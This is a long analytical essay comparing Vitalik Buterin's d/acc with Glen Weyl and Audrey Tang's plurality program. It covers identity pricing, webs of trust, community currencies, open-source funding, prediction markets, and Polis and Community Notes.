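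Buterin argues that, for voting, N identities should ideally cost N². An actor with ten times another's resources can buy ten times as many votes, and she gains ten times as much from each vote because more of her wealth depends on the result. She therefore has 100 times as much reason to get involved. She would keep her advantage if ten identities cost ten times as much as one, but at 100 times as much, the cost would rise as fast as the benefit.

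If one identity cost $1, three would cost $9 and 1,000 would cost $1 million. An activist could afford one or two extra identities, but a company that wanted a huge number couldn't afford them. In applications that give something to everyone, Buterin would make the first identity free.

Buterin also opposes giving each person a fixed number of identities. If everybody knew that each person had exactly five, an official could demand to see all five. People also need spares because pseudonyms are easily unmasked. About 33 bits, the equivalent of 33 yes-or-no answers, can single out one person among everyone alive, and AI tools can collect such clues from word choice and posting times. Buterin says he has published anonymously by writing in another language and translating the text with an AI model on his own computer.

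The N² price is hard to charge because a system that collects $5 for somebody's third identity has to know about the first two, and a pseudonym is supposed to hide that link. A zero-knowledge proof could perhaps show that an account is somebody's third without revealing the others, but it would need a reliable registry of distinct people, with the dangers Buterin has just described. The price also fails against an operator like the one in Russia. If he hires 500 people who each take a first identity, he pays 500 times the price of one identity instead of 250,000 times.

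### Vouching for one another

Buterin admits that the ideal is hard to reach and recommends *pluralistic identity*, in which no single issuer dominates. In its implicit form, which exists today, websites accept many kinds of ID, such as a Google account, a phone number or a passport. Most people have some of these, but few have all. Each extra one takes more effort to get, so the total effort of holding many identities rises steeply without anyone having to calculate it. Errors also do less harm because people can use another form of ID when one fails. Someone whose eyes are too damaged for an iris scan may have a passport, and a stateless person may have friends who can vouch for them.

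In the explicit form, people prove who they are by having others vouch for them, and those others get their standing the same way. This kind of network is often called a web of trust, and Buterin names Circles as one of the largest now running. A pseudonym could build its own reputation in such a network. The 2022 paper supports the method with a good example. When a government needs to be very sure about someone, as for a high security clearance, it interviews people who know her as well as checking her birth certificate.

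A web of trust has to stop fake members from vouching for more fake members. Under a rule IPTF plans to add to an experimental identity system, a newcomer needs three vouches, and each member can give only two in a lifetime. An attacker with 900 fake accounts could use their 1,800 vouches to admit 600 more, whose 1,200 vouches would admit another 400, and so on. The total added would never exceed 1,800, twice the original number.

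Honest people would run into the same limit. If vouches are compulsory for everyone, a community of 900 founders can never grow beyond 2,700. Raising the allowance to three or more vouches would remove the limit for both the community and the attacker. Such a network either grows slowly or needs another source of trusted members.

IPTF's working prototype addresses another danger, that people could lose the authority that issued their ID. A person enrolls once with a passport or another accepted proof, and the system adds a coded entry to Ethereum. After that, she can prove things about herself even if her government cancels the passport or shuts down the service. She also deposits 0.1 ETH (Ethereum's currency), which she gets back if she leaves. IPTF says the scheme meets Buterin's rule that N identities should cost N², but ten identities require only ten times the deposit, not a hundred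 times.

The prototype is not ready for real use. The software does not check the age and nationality people declare, and anyone who loses their secret loses the identity for good. Community recovery would address the second problem if the person belonged to enough communities.

### Agreement on plurality, disagreement on counting

All of these writers reject a single identifier for every purpose. The 2022 paper doesn't require one Soul per human. Ohlhaver and colleagues want many kinds of identity, as varied as the groups people form, and they cite Buterin's 2019 remark that a second identity should be much harder to get than the first but not impossible. Buterin's greatest fear about systems like World is that one will get close to 100% of the market, because websites could then demand it as the only way to log in.

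The two programs agree less about what an identity system should let people see. The correlation discount requires ties between people to be visible, and in their 2022 paper Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin warned against relying on new identities as the main protection from abuse. Srinivasan had proposed that people under attack could move some of their credentials to a new account. The three replied that this weakens reputation and makes it harder to find voters who act together. They preferred to give readers more context, so that anyone could see whether an attack came from strangers or from people who knew the victim.

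By 2025, Buterin was treating additional identities as a necessary protection against governments and employers. This was a change of emphasis, since the earlier paper had accepted some separation between identities and he still argued in the later essay that pseudonyms should earn reputations. The change also fits a program that starts with what an attacker could do, because a list of someone's communities is as useful to a hostile official as it is to someone running a fair vote.

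The clearest difference is over the value of counting everybody once. Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin wrote in 2022 that they did not share the ambition to build a universal basic income or a global democracy on proof of personhood. Buterin later found more modest uses for a broad count. He doubts that payments like World's regular gifts of tokens could support anybody, but thinks they could give people enough cryptocurrency to make a few transactions and use services they can't otherwise reach.

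Idena's rewards were also small, but operators still found them worth harvesting from people in poor countries. Buterin mentions an alternative that may be safer, a limited number of free transactions within each app. Operators can't easily turn those into cash, though they could still collect accounts for their votes.

Buterin hopes that systems like World will eventually merge with webs of trust, which have trouble reaching large numbers of users. He thinks the one-per-person systems could supply millions of verified people as "seeds" for a worldwide network. That would solve the shortage of trusted members that keeps IPTF's rule from scaling. But an iris scan only shows that a seed is a real person. If operators control many of the seeds, as they did at Idena, they will also choose whom those seeds vouch for.

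## Markets, money and crypto

Both programs accept markets. Weyl and Tang think nothing else connects so many people who have so little in common, and Buterin wants better ways to fund what markets neglect. They disagree about how far to trust markets and what crypto is for. Weyl and Tang trust markets to let strangers trade, as long as communities own part of the property and can shield their internal dealings from outside money. Buterin goes further and trusts well-designed betting markets to show the public what is likely to happen. He also sees crypto as a good place to develop defensive technology, while Weyl worries about some of its enthusiasts.

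### Weyl's retreat from market radicalism

BreakerMag's *Vitalik Buterin Hopes This Man's Ideas Can Break America's Political Logjam* (2019) describes *Radical Markets* as decidedly pro-market, but Weyl was already changing his mind when the profile appeared in January. That month, in *Why I Am Not A Capitalist*, Weyl (2019) argued that private property and competition work badly wherever there are *increasing returns*, meaning that people achieve more together than the sum of what they could achieve apart. His examples included cities, insurance pools, news reporting, data and the climate, and he blamed most big political problems on a failure to handle such cases.

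Competitive wages can add up to more than a firm produces. Suppose ten workers make 100 chairs and nine make 81, so the tenth adds 19. A competitive market pays every worker what the last one adds. Ten workers would then earn 190 chairs' worth of wages, but they make only 100 chairs. A firm can survive in such an industry if it grows big enough to set its own prices, and Weyl expects privately owned networks to turn into monopolies.

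Governments patch the problem with research grants, social insurance and antitrust law. Weyl thinks these measures follow no common principle, and that nobody even claims one-person-one-vote is efficient in the way economists claim markets are. His essay is, as he says, almost all criticism. It makes a good case that competition fails here but doesn't show that anything else works better.

Weyl was slower to criticize his own book. In *What is RadicalxChange?* (February 2019), he wrote only that his views had "evolved and broadened significantly". In *Radical Exchange 2.0* (December 2019), he wrote that the book had spread the mistake of treating people as isolated individuals. A year later, in *Why I Am not a Market Radical* (2020), he explained how that mistake had affected each of the book's proposals.

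Weyl's main example is an auction for a work of art with four bidders. Two are collectors who share an office in New York, the third is a public gallery in the city that both of them give money to, and the fourth is the government of a developing country that wants the work returned. Each collector is nearly as happy if the other wins, because the work will hang in their office anyway, and both would be glad to see the gallery get it cheaply. The government therefore faces three rivals who barely compete with one another, so the result resembles a rigged auction even though nobody has made a secret agreement. Weyl concludes that a fair auction would have to take account of how the bidders are connected.

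In 2020 he still called many of the book's ideas fundamental advances, and he knew of no large-scale harm from using them. But he worried that some of the people who liked them most, including many in the blockchain community, might impose such rules from above instead of trying them out.

### Property with more than one owner

Weyl and Tang's alternative to full private ownership is *partial common ownership*. It adapts the Harberger tax, under which owners declare a price for their property, pay tax on that price, and must sell to anyone who offers it. If a building earns $100,000 a year and investors expect a 5% return, it would sell for $2 million without the tax. With a yearly tax of 5% of the declared price, it would sell for $1 million, because the owner would pay $50,000 in tax and keep $50,000, a 5% return on the purchase price. The public in effect owns half of the building without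 having to run it.

*Radical Markets* proposed that a sort of world government return the revenue to individuals. By 2020 Weyl thought it should go to overlapping groups, from condominium boards to nations, which would spend it on the shared goods that make property valuable.

The social-markets chapter of *Plurality* bases its hopes for such taxes on the Henry George theorem, which states roughly that well-designed taxes on common property can raise enough to fund every shared investment worth making. A good school, for example, raises the price of nearby land because families have to live near it, so a land tax can recover its cost. But a software library used on every continent doesn't raise the price of any particular plot, and neither do many of the public goods Buterin cares about.

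A rule that forces sales is also hard on people who need to stay where they are. A family bakery can keep buyers away only by declaring a high price and paying more tax. To address this, Weyl and Tang suggest that communities vote on how people use land and other assets. That would bring back something like zoning, which they criticize in the same chapter as rigid and easy for interest groups to capture. The tax has some precedent in Taiwan, which has used self-assessment for land for many years, and some digital artworks now carry similar terms on blockchains, where software can enforce the sale.

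### Money that is costly to take out

Weyl and Tang also want communities to have their own currencies. In a passage that Buterin quotes in his review, they give housing vouchers, tickets for rides at a fair and a university's meal credits as examples. Two universities in the same town might accept each other's credits, but a student could not sell hers for dollars unless the community agreed.

Local currencies usually fail because people who can swap them freely for dollars would rather have the dollars. To address this, RadicalxChange's *Plural Money* proposes an exit tax. Members would deposit ordinary money in a shared pool and receive community currency, which they could spend freely with one another, but anyone who changed it back would pay the tax into the community's treasury.

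If the tax is 20%, a carpenter who has earned 100 units can spend them in the village or exchange them for $80 to spend elsewhere. Her neighbors can therefore charge up to 25% more than outsiders and still keep her business. The tax works like a small tariff, protecting people who charge too much as well as people who deserve support.

RadicalxChange tried the design in 2024 at two "pop-up villages", temporary communities of people who come to live and work together. It started with Edge Esmeralda in California, followed by Edge City Lanna in Thailand, where the organizers added markets and a "fiscal stimulus". RadicalxChange says the additions made the currency more useful and valuable, but it gives no figures. A temporary village is also a poor test of whether money stays in a community, because the members all leave when it ends. In a permanent community, as RadicalxChange acknowledges,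 a high exit tax might make members feel trapped, while a low one would let value leave the community.

### What crypto is for

Buterin's 2025 essay on d/acc also mentions Edge City's gathering in Thailand, where people used Cursive, an app that lets users find interests they share while keeping the rest private. The same circle of experimental villages has thus tried both a plurality currency and a d/acc privacy tool.

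The two programs also share the complaint that web3 is too financial. Weyl and colleagues, including Buterin, made it in 2022 when they proposed soulbound tokens. They wrote that web3 dealt mainly in tradable assets and neglected relationships of trust, and they hoped to escape "today's hyper-financialization".

By 2025, Buterin saw a broader role for crypto. He describes d/acc as an extension of crypto's values, such as decentralization and resistance to censorship, to other areas of technology. He also expects crypto to supply tools. Wallets and DAOs hold money that a thief can take in seconds, so their developers have good reason to work on secure hardware and on *formal verification*, which mathematically proves that a program does what its specification requires. Power stations and hospitals could use the same methods.

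In Buterin's view, the money in crypto is useful because it makes people careful. He likes that crypto communities do high-stakes things together instead of only talking, and he thinks this makes them good places to test technologies that work on whole groups, such as defenses against disease and misinformation. The results may not carry over to other people, since someone who flies to a pop-up village to try new software is probably more patient with it than her neighbors at home.

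### Paying for open source

Both programs want outside funding for widely used software that nobody pays for. Buterin still uses the ordinary market as his standard, hoping for a method that funds public goods about as accurately, fairly and openly as markets fund private ones. Weyl and Tang care more about whether a funding method brings different groups together.

Buterin knows that many people distrust the phrase "public goods", partly because they suspect that funders reward whatever sounds good and partly because governments have used the term to justify central planning. In *We should talk less about public goods funding* (2025), he proposes talking about open source instead. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* (2025), he adds that open-source projects are not all equally valuable and that funders should pick the ones that truly benefit humanity.

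That requires a way of ranking projects, and he is dissatisfied with the existing ones. Quadratic funding easily becomes a popularity contest in which apps that people see every day collect money while the small packages those apps depend on get none. Optimism has relied on a small group of expert voters, which reduces the problem but gives an advantage to anyone who knows the experts.

His latest attempt, *deep funding*, starts from the observation that people are bad at answering big questions. In one well-known study, people offered roughly $80 whether it would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. So in deep funding, jurors judge whether project A or project B did more for some project C that depends on both, and by how much, instead of estimating what a project is worth to humanity.

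Suppose a wallet app earns $100,000, and jurors credit 30% of its success to a cryptography library and half of the library's success to a tiny arithmetic package. The library is due $30,000 and passes $15,000 of it to the package, whose maintainer never had to campaign for the money. Each juror answers only a small random sample of the questions. Anyone may submit an AI model that predicts all the answers, and the system combines the models in the proportions that best match the jurors' answers. This is a sensible way to save the jurors' time, but the models are fitted to the jury's judgments, and someone still has to choose the jury.

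The larger problem is where the money comes from. According to *Plurality*, Gitcoin and similar platforms have channeled more than $100 million to projects. The sums vary widely, and the book's own page had raised $332.84 from 87 people by February 2024. Ethereum's core software depends heavily on one nonprofit, the Ethereum Foundation. *A Roadmap for Funding Ethereum’s Open Source Infrastructure*, an undated proposal posted on an Ethereum research forum when ETH traded below $2,000, calls the Foundation a stopgap with a finite supply of money.

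The proposal also describes how fear of a funding shortage could make the shortage worse. If people fear that Ethereum will run out of funding, they value ETH less, its price falls, and the Foundation has still less to spend. Even discussing the shortage could start this process. As a remedy, the proposal suggests that every app, DAO and network built on Ethereum fund the software it relies on.

Balvi began with a windfall from a joke currency, and the Foundation's budget rises and falls with the price of ETH, so speculation pays for the public good in both cases. This is awkward for the idea that crypto can pay for d/acc. If apps and networks kept funding their dependencies through a long fall in prices, that would be good evidence for Buterin's view. If the payments stopped whenever prices fell, the 2022 complaint about financialization would apply to the part of crypto that d/acc needs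 most.

### Betting markets as a source of news

Buterin has long liked prediction markets. In *From prediction markets to info finance*, he recalls writing in 2014 about futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for governing by such markets, and winning $58,000 betting on the 2020 American election. He grants that betting on elections as mere gambling is of little interest, and he cares more about people who read the markets but never bet.

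*Info finance* is his name for markets designed with that reader in mind. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024), a post on an economics blog, quotes his method, which is to start with a fact you want to know and then design a market that elicits it from traders. Bettors supply the predictions and readers use them, so the forecast is a public good. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance has a Future!* (2024) gives the example of an automated news video by the writer Packy McCormick. The video takes its odds from Polymarket, a large crypto prediction market, and AI systems add the background, write the script and read it in his voice.

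Buterin's own example is Elon Musk's claim in 2024 that civil war in Britain was inevitable. Bettors on Polymarket put the chance at 3%, but Buterin thought even that was far too high and bet against a war. No war followed, but one event is weak evidence that a forecast was accurate, since the same outcome would have been likely even if the chance of war had been 20%.

Bettors in a prediction market pass money among themselves, so a skilled one can earn a living only from people who bet badly or from a sponsor who subsidizes the market. Without either, few experts would take part. Info finance may therefore depend on the gambling that Buterin finds uninteresting.

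### A million dollars from one person or from a million

Prediction markets give more weight to the beliefs of people who bet more money, and Buterin accepts that this keeps them from being plural in Weyl and Tang's sense. Suppose one bettor with $1 million thinks an event has an 80% chance, while a million people with $1 each think it has a 20% chance. If everyone bets by the Kelly criterion, which makes their money grow fastest over many bets, the market price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by their money. Each side has $1 million, so the price is 50%.

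The price alone isn't enough to judge whether 50% is a good estimate. By Weyl's argument from the jury theorem, the price should be close to 20% if the million people have independent clues, but they may all be relying on one source. The rich bettor may have spent months on research or done none.

Buterin's fix is to give each person a subsidy to bet with. If each of the million people gets $10, their side has $11 million against the rich bettor's $1 million, and the price falls to 25%. He would also have to stop people from letting others bet the subsidy for them. If the rich bettor controlled three in ten of the subsidies, the price would rise to 40%. Operators on Idena gathered accounts similarly, so the subsidy needs more than proof that each account belongs to a human.

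Subsidized markets are attractive partly because they are fair, and Buterin says there are also mathematical arguments that they could draw out people's knowledge better than ordinary ones. For example, a nurse who has noticed an unusual number of fevers has little reason to risk her own money in a market on epidemics, but a free $10 to bet would give her a reason to share what she knows.

But the repair counts people without considering the ties between them. A million subscribers to one newspaper would get a million subsidies, and Weyl's objection to plain quadratic funding applies here too. A correlation discount would answer that objection, but, as at Gitcoin, it would also penalize people who reached the same conclusion independently.

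### When a price deserves trust

The simplest test of a prediction market is calibration. About 30% of the events it prices at 30% should happen. A market could pass by giving every event the long-run average, so it also has to beat polls, expert panels and unweighted averages of many people's guesses on the same questions. If prices clearly beat the unweighted averages, Buterin is right that people think better when their own money is at risk. If the averages do as well, betting adds little, and Weyl and Tang can have the forecasts without the financial market. Buterin's own $58,000 in winnings is ambiguous evidence, because a bettor who wins by skill has found a wrong price but has also helped to correct it.

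Manipulation matters most when people act on the price. In Buterin's story about 2042, a market shows a 60% chance of a sizable outbreak. Suppose honest bettors have $1 million in that market and somebody who wants the public to relax stakes $2 million against an outbreak. By the same weighted average, the price drops to 20%. If the honest estimate is right, this costs the manipulator $1 million on average, which a government could easily afford but most individuals could not. Other bettors can earn that money by pushing the price back, so the attack fails if enough of them notice in time. It would be useful to know how long distorted prices last, especially in small markets on local questions, where a manipulator needs the least money.

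Insiders are a harder case for prediction markets. A laboratory worker who bets on an outbreak before it is officially announced makes the price more accurate, which helps people who use the market for information. But ordinary bettors lose to her and may stop betting. She also has a reason to keep quiet until she has placed her bet, and a colleague who can delay a test result can bet on the delay. Buterin judges a market by whether it draws out information, and by that standard her bet looks good. Weyl and Tang think markets tend to corrode other ways of working together, so they would also have to consider how her bet affects trust inside the laboratory.

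Total betting volume is a poor measure of how useful these markets are to the public. A thousand dollars bet on whether a bridge will open on time could help a whole town more than a million dollars bet on a football match, which may only entertain the bettors. A better measure is the share of markets whose prices informed a decision by someone who wasn't betting. If that share were small, info finance would look like a by-product of gambling, though Buterin could still reply that the gamblers' losses pay the experts.

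### Better and worse ideas

Buterin offers prediction markets as an answer to his complaint that *Plurality* has no notion of better and worse ideas. Other writers who share his concern want to limit democracy. Garett Jones's *10% Less Democracy*, for example, recommends longer terms of office and more appointed officials. Buterin wants to reward good judgment without giving power to the rich or to experts as a class. Anyone can take part in a prediction market, and people who are often right gain money and, with it, more influence on later prices.

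The charge is a little unfair to Weyl and Tang. Their chapter on markets lists prediction markets as useful, for example for forecasting a new product's sales. They also wrote the book using the Plural Management Protocol, in which contributors decide which work to include partly by predicting what the others will decide. The protocol gives more authority to people whose judgment the group's trusted members come to value, so it does rank people by their record.

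The protocol scores predictions against the group's decision, while a prediction market scores them against events. A contributor who spots a mistake that everyone else has missed will predict the group badly and lose authority under the protocol, whereas in a prediction market she would win money once the mistake came to light. Buterin's method therefore rewards the lone expert better on matters of fact. Many disputes, however, are never settled by an event. A market can forecast whether a regulator will approve a drug, but no event settles whether the drug is worth its price. Buterin accepts a limit of this sort, since he wants preferences to be set outside the market.

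He also suggests ways to combine the two approaches. One is to run a discussion beside the market on Polis, an online tool where people vote on one another's statements, and to give more weight to participants whose soulbound tokens prove a good betting record. Another, for public goods, is to have people vote afterward, with some form of quadratic voting, on which projects had proved valuable, while investors bet beforehand on the result. Because the investors would be forecasting a vote, any bias in the vote would pass into the price. For example, if the voters had never heard of the arithmetic package that the wallet app depends on, a good bettor would predict that it gets nothing.

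## Cooperation across difference or defense against attack

Polis, the discussion tool that Buterin would like to run beside prediction markets, had an early test in a 2015 dispute over Uber in Taiwan. Uber drivers without professional licenses were picking up strangers, and many people thought the company was undercutting ordinary taxis. The taxi drivers were under attack in Buterin's broad sense, and d/acc is concerned with how people in that position can be safe. Tang and other organizers instead asked everyone how they felt about the new service and looked for rules that drivers, passengers and people worried about rural areas could all accept. After three weeks the participants agreed on a set of proposals, which the government turned into law, and Uber now runs a legal taxi fleet there.

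Tang sees conflict more as energy for making something together than as something to suppress. A referendum on Uber might have left 51% of voters feeling they had won and 49% feeling hurt and ready to fight the next round. But Uber and the taxi drivers both wanted to keep carrying passengers, so a bargain was possible. d/acc is built for opponents such as ransomware gangs, with whom no such bargain is possible.

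### What Tang and Weyl have said about d/acc

Tang has endorsed d/acc by name. In a podcast conversation (Tang and Hagens, 2025), the host, Nate Hagens, asked whether plurality was a decentralized version of the singularity, the point at which AI improves itself without human control. Tang replied that plurality was an acceleration for decentralization, democracy and defense, and that Buterin called this d/acc. For Tang, this acceleration spreads abilities to more communities, and each community can steer the ones it uses.

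Tang's version of d/acc replaces Buterin's word "differential" with steering. In an interview with journalists the same month, Tang (2025) rejected both accelerating AI and braking it, and asked for a more responsive steering wheel. Tang argued that when people notice a harm, they should quickly gather many views, find a response that most can accept, and carry it out. Tang complains that societies took almost ten years to do this with social media.

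Buterin wants to choose in advance which technologies to speed up, while Tang wants the public to be able to correct any technology once it starts doing harm. Tang's approach avoids having to sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones, which Nielsen found very difficult, but it is less help against a virus that kills people in its first few weeks.

Tang argues that defense has to be distributed because attacks now are. Investigators once looked for child abuse images by comparing files with a central database of known ones. Now anyone with a laptop can generate new images, so Tang wants detection software on every phone. To build open tools of this kind, Tang helped launch ROOST with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Tang says that publishing such tools doesn't arm criminals, who can already make the images.

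Tang supports this with the history of encryption, where experts learned over thirty years that a published design is safer than a secret one. The comparison is only partly right, because an encryption system stays safe after publication by keeping its users' keys secret, and an image detector has no key. A criminal with a copy can keep altering an image until the detector misses it. Open publication may still be the better choice, because many more people can then improve the detector.

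The connection between the programs is especially close in Taiwan, where it also works as a pun. On becoming digital minister in 2016, Tang pointed out that the Mandarin word for digital, *shuwei*, also means plural. In *The Will of D*, mashbean (2025), the pseudonymous head of Taiwan's digital identity wallet project, adds that a word for "defensive", written with different characters, sounds the same.

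No comparable statement by Weyl is easy to find. Buterin thanks both him and Tang for discussing the 2024 review, which praises one phone feature as d/acc technology, so Weyl probably knew the idea well. His opinion of it has to be inferred from his own program. Of the three dangers he names, d/acc directly addresses conflict and centralization. He would probably ask who is being defended. If a person is an intersection of groups, a tool that shields her from strangers may also cut off the ties that make her who she is. Weyl might not draw this conclusion himself.

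### Survive and thrive

Buterin has tried twice to connect cooperation with defense. *My techno-optimism* has a section called "Social technology beyond the 'defense' framing". In his later summary of the idea, defensive social technology helps a community stay together and talk sensibly while under attack, and "progressive" social technology helps it make better judgments. His examples of the progressive kind were Polis and prediction markets.

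In January 2025, Buterin admitted that this had felt disconnected from the rest of the argument, as if he had described a safer world and then added some unrelated ideas for a better one. He therefore added an axis from "survive" to "thrive" to his chart of defensive technologies, and argued that the same science often serves both goals. Cheap imaging devices could treat tiny blood clots and also help connect brains to computers. Zero-knowledge proofs protect privacy, which makes people more willing to share data for research. He also paired Community Notes, a tool for highly adversarial settings, with Polis, a tool for reasonably cooperative ones, because very similar ideas lie behind both.

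The new axis shows that building for defense often helps cooperation too, but it doesn't show which to choose when the two conflict, as they do when a fair vote requires knowing who belongs to which group and a dissident needs to hide their membership. Buterin also explains d/acc as a way to give people freedom from interference along with the knowledge and resources to shape their own lives, all of which an individual can have alone. Tang talks about empowerment too, but includes the ability to understand one another and decide things together.

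Still, Buterin sometimes judges d/acc by a plural standard that Weyl and Tang would share. He was most pleased that people from very different fields became interested in one another's work at the d/acc day at Devcon, unlike the long operas he sat through at school, which he knew he was supposed to appreciate but found boring. He said it is easy to hold an event with diverse guests and hard to make them relate to each other.

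### How the two tools find agreement

In Polis, participants see short statements written by other participants and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to the statements, which Tang says leaves trolls no room to grow. The software groups people who vote alike and then looks for statements that every group supports.

One of its measures multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 800 city residents and 200 villagers discuss transport. If 95% of the city residents and 10% of the villagers support a statement, it has the support of 78% of everyone and scores 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. A statement with 60% support in both groups scores 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, so it ranks higher although fewer people agree with it.

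Community Notes has to judge whether a correction to a post is good enough to show to everyone on X. Contributors rate proposed notes as helpful or not. The software gives each rater a position *p* on a scale, gives each note a slant *s* on the same scale, and gives each note a helpfulness score *h*. It then chooses the values that best reproduce the actual ratings through a formula like this:

rating = h + p × s

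The software derives the scale from the ratings, without a preset meaning, and in the United States the scale is close to the political left-right divide.

Suppose 90 raters at position −1 all call a note helpful, which counts as 1, and 10 raters at +1 all call it unhelpful, which counts as 0. The fitted helpfulness is h = 0.5 and the fitted slant is s = −0.5, even though 90% of the raters liked the note. A note with an average rating of 0.8 from both sides has a helpfulness of 0.8 and no slant. The full version also adjusts for raters who approve of nearly everything and holds scores down for notes with few ratings. X shows a note to everyone only when its score passes a threshold.

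Tang says that X, Meta and YouTube adopted "the same algorithm" as Polis. More accurately, they adopted the same principle, since Polis sorts people into groups and Community Notes places them along a line. Both tools follow Weyl's rule that agreement across a divide deserves extra weight. But they also work the way Buterin prefers, because they infer the divide from the votes without needing a record of anyone's memberships.

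Community Notes is designed to handle more abuse than Polis is. Its contributors need an account at least six months old and a verified phone number, and they must rate other people's notes well before they can write their own. A Polis organizer can open a discussion to anyone who has the link.

### What Community Notes has achieved

Buterin wrote in 2025 that Community Notes was "continuing to shine", but he gave no measurements. Researchers have since found that the notes have a large effect, but that it usually comes too late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin, Ugander and colleagues, 2025) followed about 40,000 posts for which somebody had proposed a note, and compared each post that received one with a weighted mix of similar posts that did not. Once a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46%, likes by about 44% and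 views by about 14%.

Over a post's whole life, however, the notes cut reposts by only about 12% and views by less than 6%. The two figures for reposts imply that only about a quarter of a typical post's reposts would have come after the note. This helps explain an earlier result. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian, Pröllochs and colleagues (2024) found no significant drop in engagement with misleading posts after the system became public. They suspected that notes were too slow for the early hours, when posts spread fastest.

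Many proposed notes never appear. In *Rated Not Helpful*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the American election, each with a proposed note that the group considered accurate. On 209 of them, X had not shown the note to all users. The group chose the posts and judged the notes itself, so the share may not be typical, but the pattern follows from the design. The more a false claim matters to one political side, the fewer people on that side will call the correction helpful, so the tool is weakest in the disputes that a propagandist would choose.

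Tang also thinks Community Notes acts too late, because a polarizing post is already spreading by the time the note appears. One remedy is to rank the main feed by how well posts connect communities, as the prosocial media proposal suggests. Another is "pre-bunking", which means spreading a shared message before people split into two camps. Early in 2020, some Taiwanese people trusted only the highest grade of mask, while others thought masks did harm. The government published a picture of a Shiba Inu with a paw to its mouth and told people to wear a mask to keep their unwashed hands off their faces. Everybody could agree about washing hands, and Tang says tap water use went up.

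The dog message avoided a quarrel by avoiding the question of how the virus spread. Covid is airborne, so the message gave people a weak reason for a useful habit. Water use measures handwashing, not infections. A defensive program would have to find out which side was right about airborne spread, even if the answer divided people.

### Paying to take money away

Polis and Community Notes both collect judgments about statements. In its fifth round, after the dispute over Twitter influencers, Gitcoin tried to collect judgments about harm and attach money to them. Any money that Buterin's negative contributions took from one project would in effect go to the others.

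If quadratic funding allows negative contributions, a small one can reduce a project's funding by far more than its own amount. A project with 100 donors of $1 each is due $10,000. If an opponent pays $1 and the formula subtracts the square root of that payment, the sum of the square roots falls from 100 to 99 and the project is due $9,801. The opponent's $1 removes $199, nearly as much as the $201 that $1 from a new supporter would have added.

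People might pay to take money away from a rival project to help their own favorite, but this does little in a large round. In a fixed pool with two equal projects, a dollar against the rival raises the favorite's share about as much as a dollar in its support. With 100 equal projects, a dollar of support raises the favorite's share by about 2%, while a dollar against one rival raises it by about 0.02%, because 99 projects share what the rival loses. In a large round, then, the people who pay to take money away are mostly those who think a project is harmful or who dislike the people behind it.

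Many people hated the idea, and the arithmetic supports Buterin's view that the problem was more the psychology of punishing than the money. In the passage Nielsen quotes, Buterin adds that even very democratic organizations often leave decisions about harm to a central board. Nielsen compares the reaction to the public dislike of short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. He notes that short sellers were the heroes of *The Big Short*, but thinks it took its author, Michael Lewis, a lot of skill to make them so.

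One unpopular experiment is weak evidence for a general law about how groups punish, but many people will recognize the pattern from their own clubs and workplaces. D/acc avoids much of this problem by preferring protections that don't require judging anyone. Some harms will still require a judgment, and Buterin's own observation suggests that a court or a board will have to make it. His later proposals on AI rely on legal liability, and therefore on courts.

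The lesson counts more against plurality, because funding rules and tools for finding agreement work best when people are choosing among good things. One possible fix is to borrow from Community Notes, which lets a crowd act against a post only when people who usually disagree both approve. Negative contributions could work the same way, so that a project would lose money only if several different groups objected to it. This would stop one faction from punishing another, but it would also leave a small group without help when only that group is harmed.

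### Defenses need shared rules

Taiwan's campaign against fake advertisements is a good test of whether defense can work without cooperation. In 2024, scammers were running ads with an AI-generated version of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that talked with anyone who clicked. Electronic signatures can show whether the real Huang approved an ad, but people still have to decide what should happen to an unsigned ad and who should pay when it ruins somebody.

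The government sent a text message to 200,000 random phone numbers, asking what should be done about false information online. Perhaps 2,000 people volunteered to discuss it, and the organizers chose 450 who matched the population by age, gender and place. They met online in groups of ten, with 30 rooms for ordinary citizens and 15 for people who worked in media. Software transcribed the discussions, prompted quiet members and summarized what the rooms had in common. Experts commented before a second session.

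One group might suggest treating every ad as a scam until a real person signed it. Another might want Facebook to repay a victim's whole loss, since it could easily afford a fine, and a third might propose slowing connections to Facebook if the company refused to cooperate. More than 85% of participants, across party lines, supported the final package. The government published a draft law in May, and parliament passed it quickly although no party had a majority.

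Tang calls fraudulent ads on Facebook and YouTube in Taiwan "a solved problem" but gives no counts, and scammers may have moved to private messages. It is better established that a large and varied group agreed on how to punish a harm, which limits how far Buterin's lesson from Gitcoin applies. It helped that, as Tang says, no party favors fraud, whereas the influencers at Gitcoin had fans. The participants were also writing a rule for companies instead of taking money from a person they disliked.

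The claim that defense without cooperation leaves the rules about threats undecided is strongest where people must first decide what counts as a threat. It is much weaker for air filters, which remove a virus regardless of who brought it. Somebody still has to pay for the filters, though, and Buterin accepts that tools for cooperation could be used to organize funding for any other defense.

Taiwan's identity wallet falls somewhere between cooperation and defense. It gives citizens control of their own credentials, but mashbean, who leads the project, says it "lacks solidarity tools and governance models". In the same talk, mashbean observes that Taiwanese protesters learned to gather online but not to form lasting associations there. A secure wallet lets a citizen refuse to show a credential, but she needs other people to change which credentials the state demands.

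### Agreement can be captured

Conversely, cooperation without defense is open to capture, as an example using Polis shows. Suppose two real groups each support a statement at a rate of 80%, so that it scores 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). An attacker then adds a few dozen accounts that vote against almost everything. If the software treats them as a third group, with 5% agreement, the score drops to 0.032 (0.64 × 0.05). Group size doesn't affect the score, so a small number of fake accounts can veto a compromise between thousands of people.

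Community Notes is better protected against attackers who want to approve a bad note than against those who want to block a good one. To push a bad note through, an attacker needs accounts that have built up a rating history on both sides, but blocking a good note takes only enough unhelpful ratings from one side. Rules that require agreement between opponents protect a decision from capture at the expense of making it easier to block. That is a serious weakness in a tool that corrects propaganda, since the propagandist succeeds when no correction appears.

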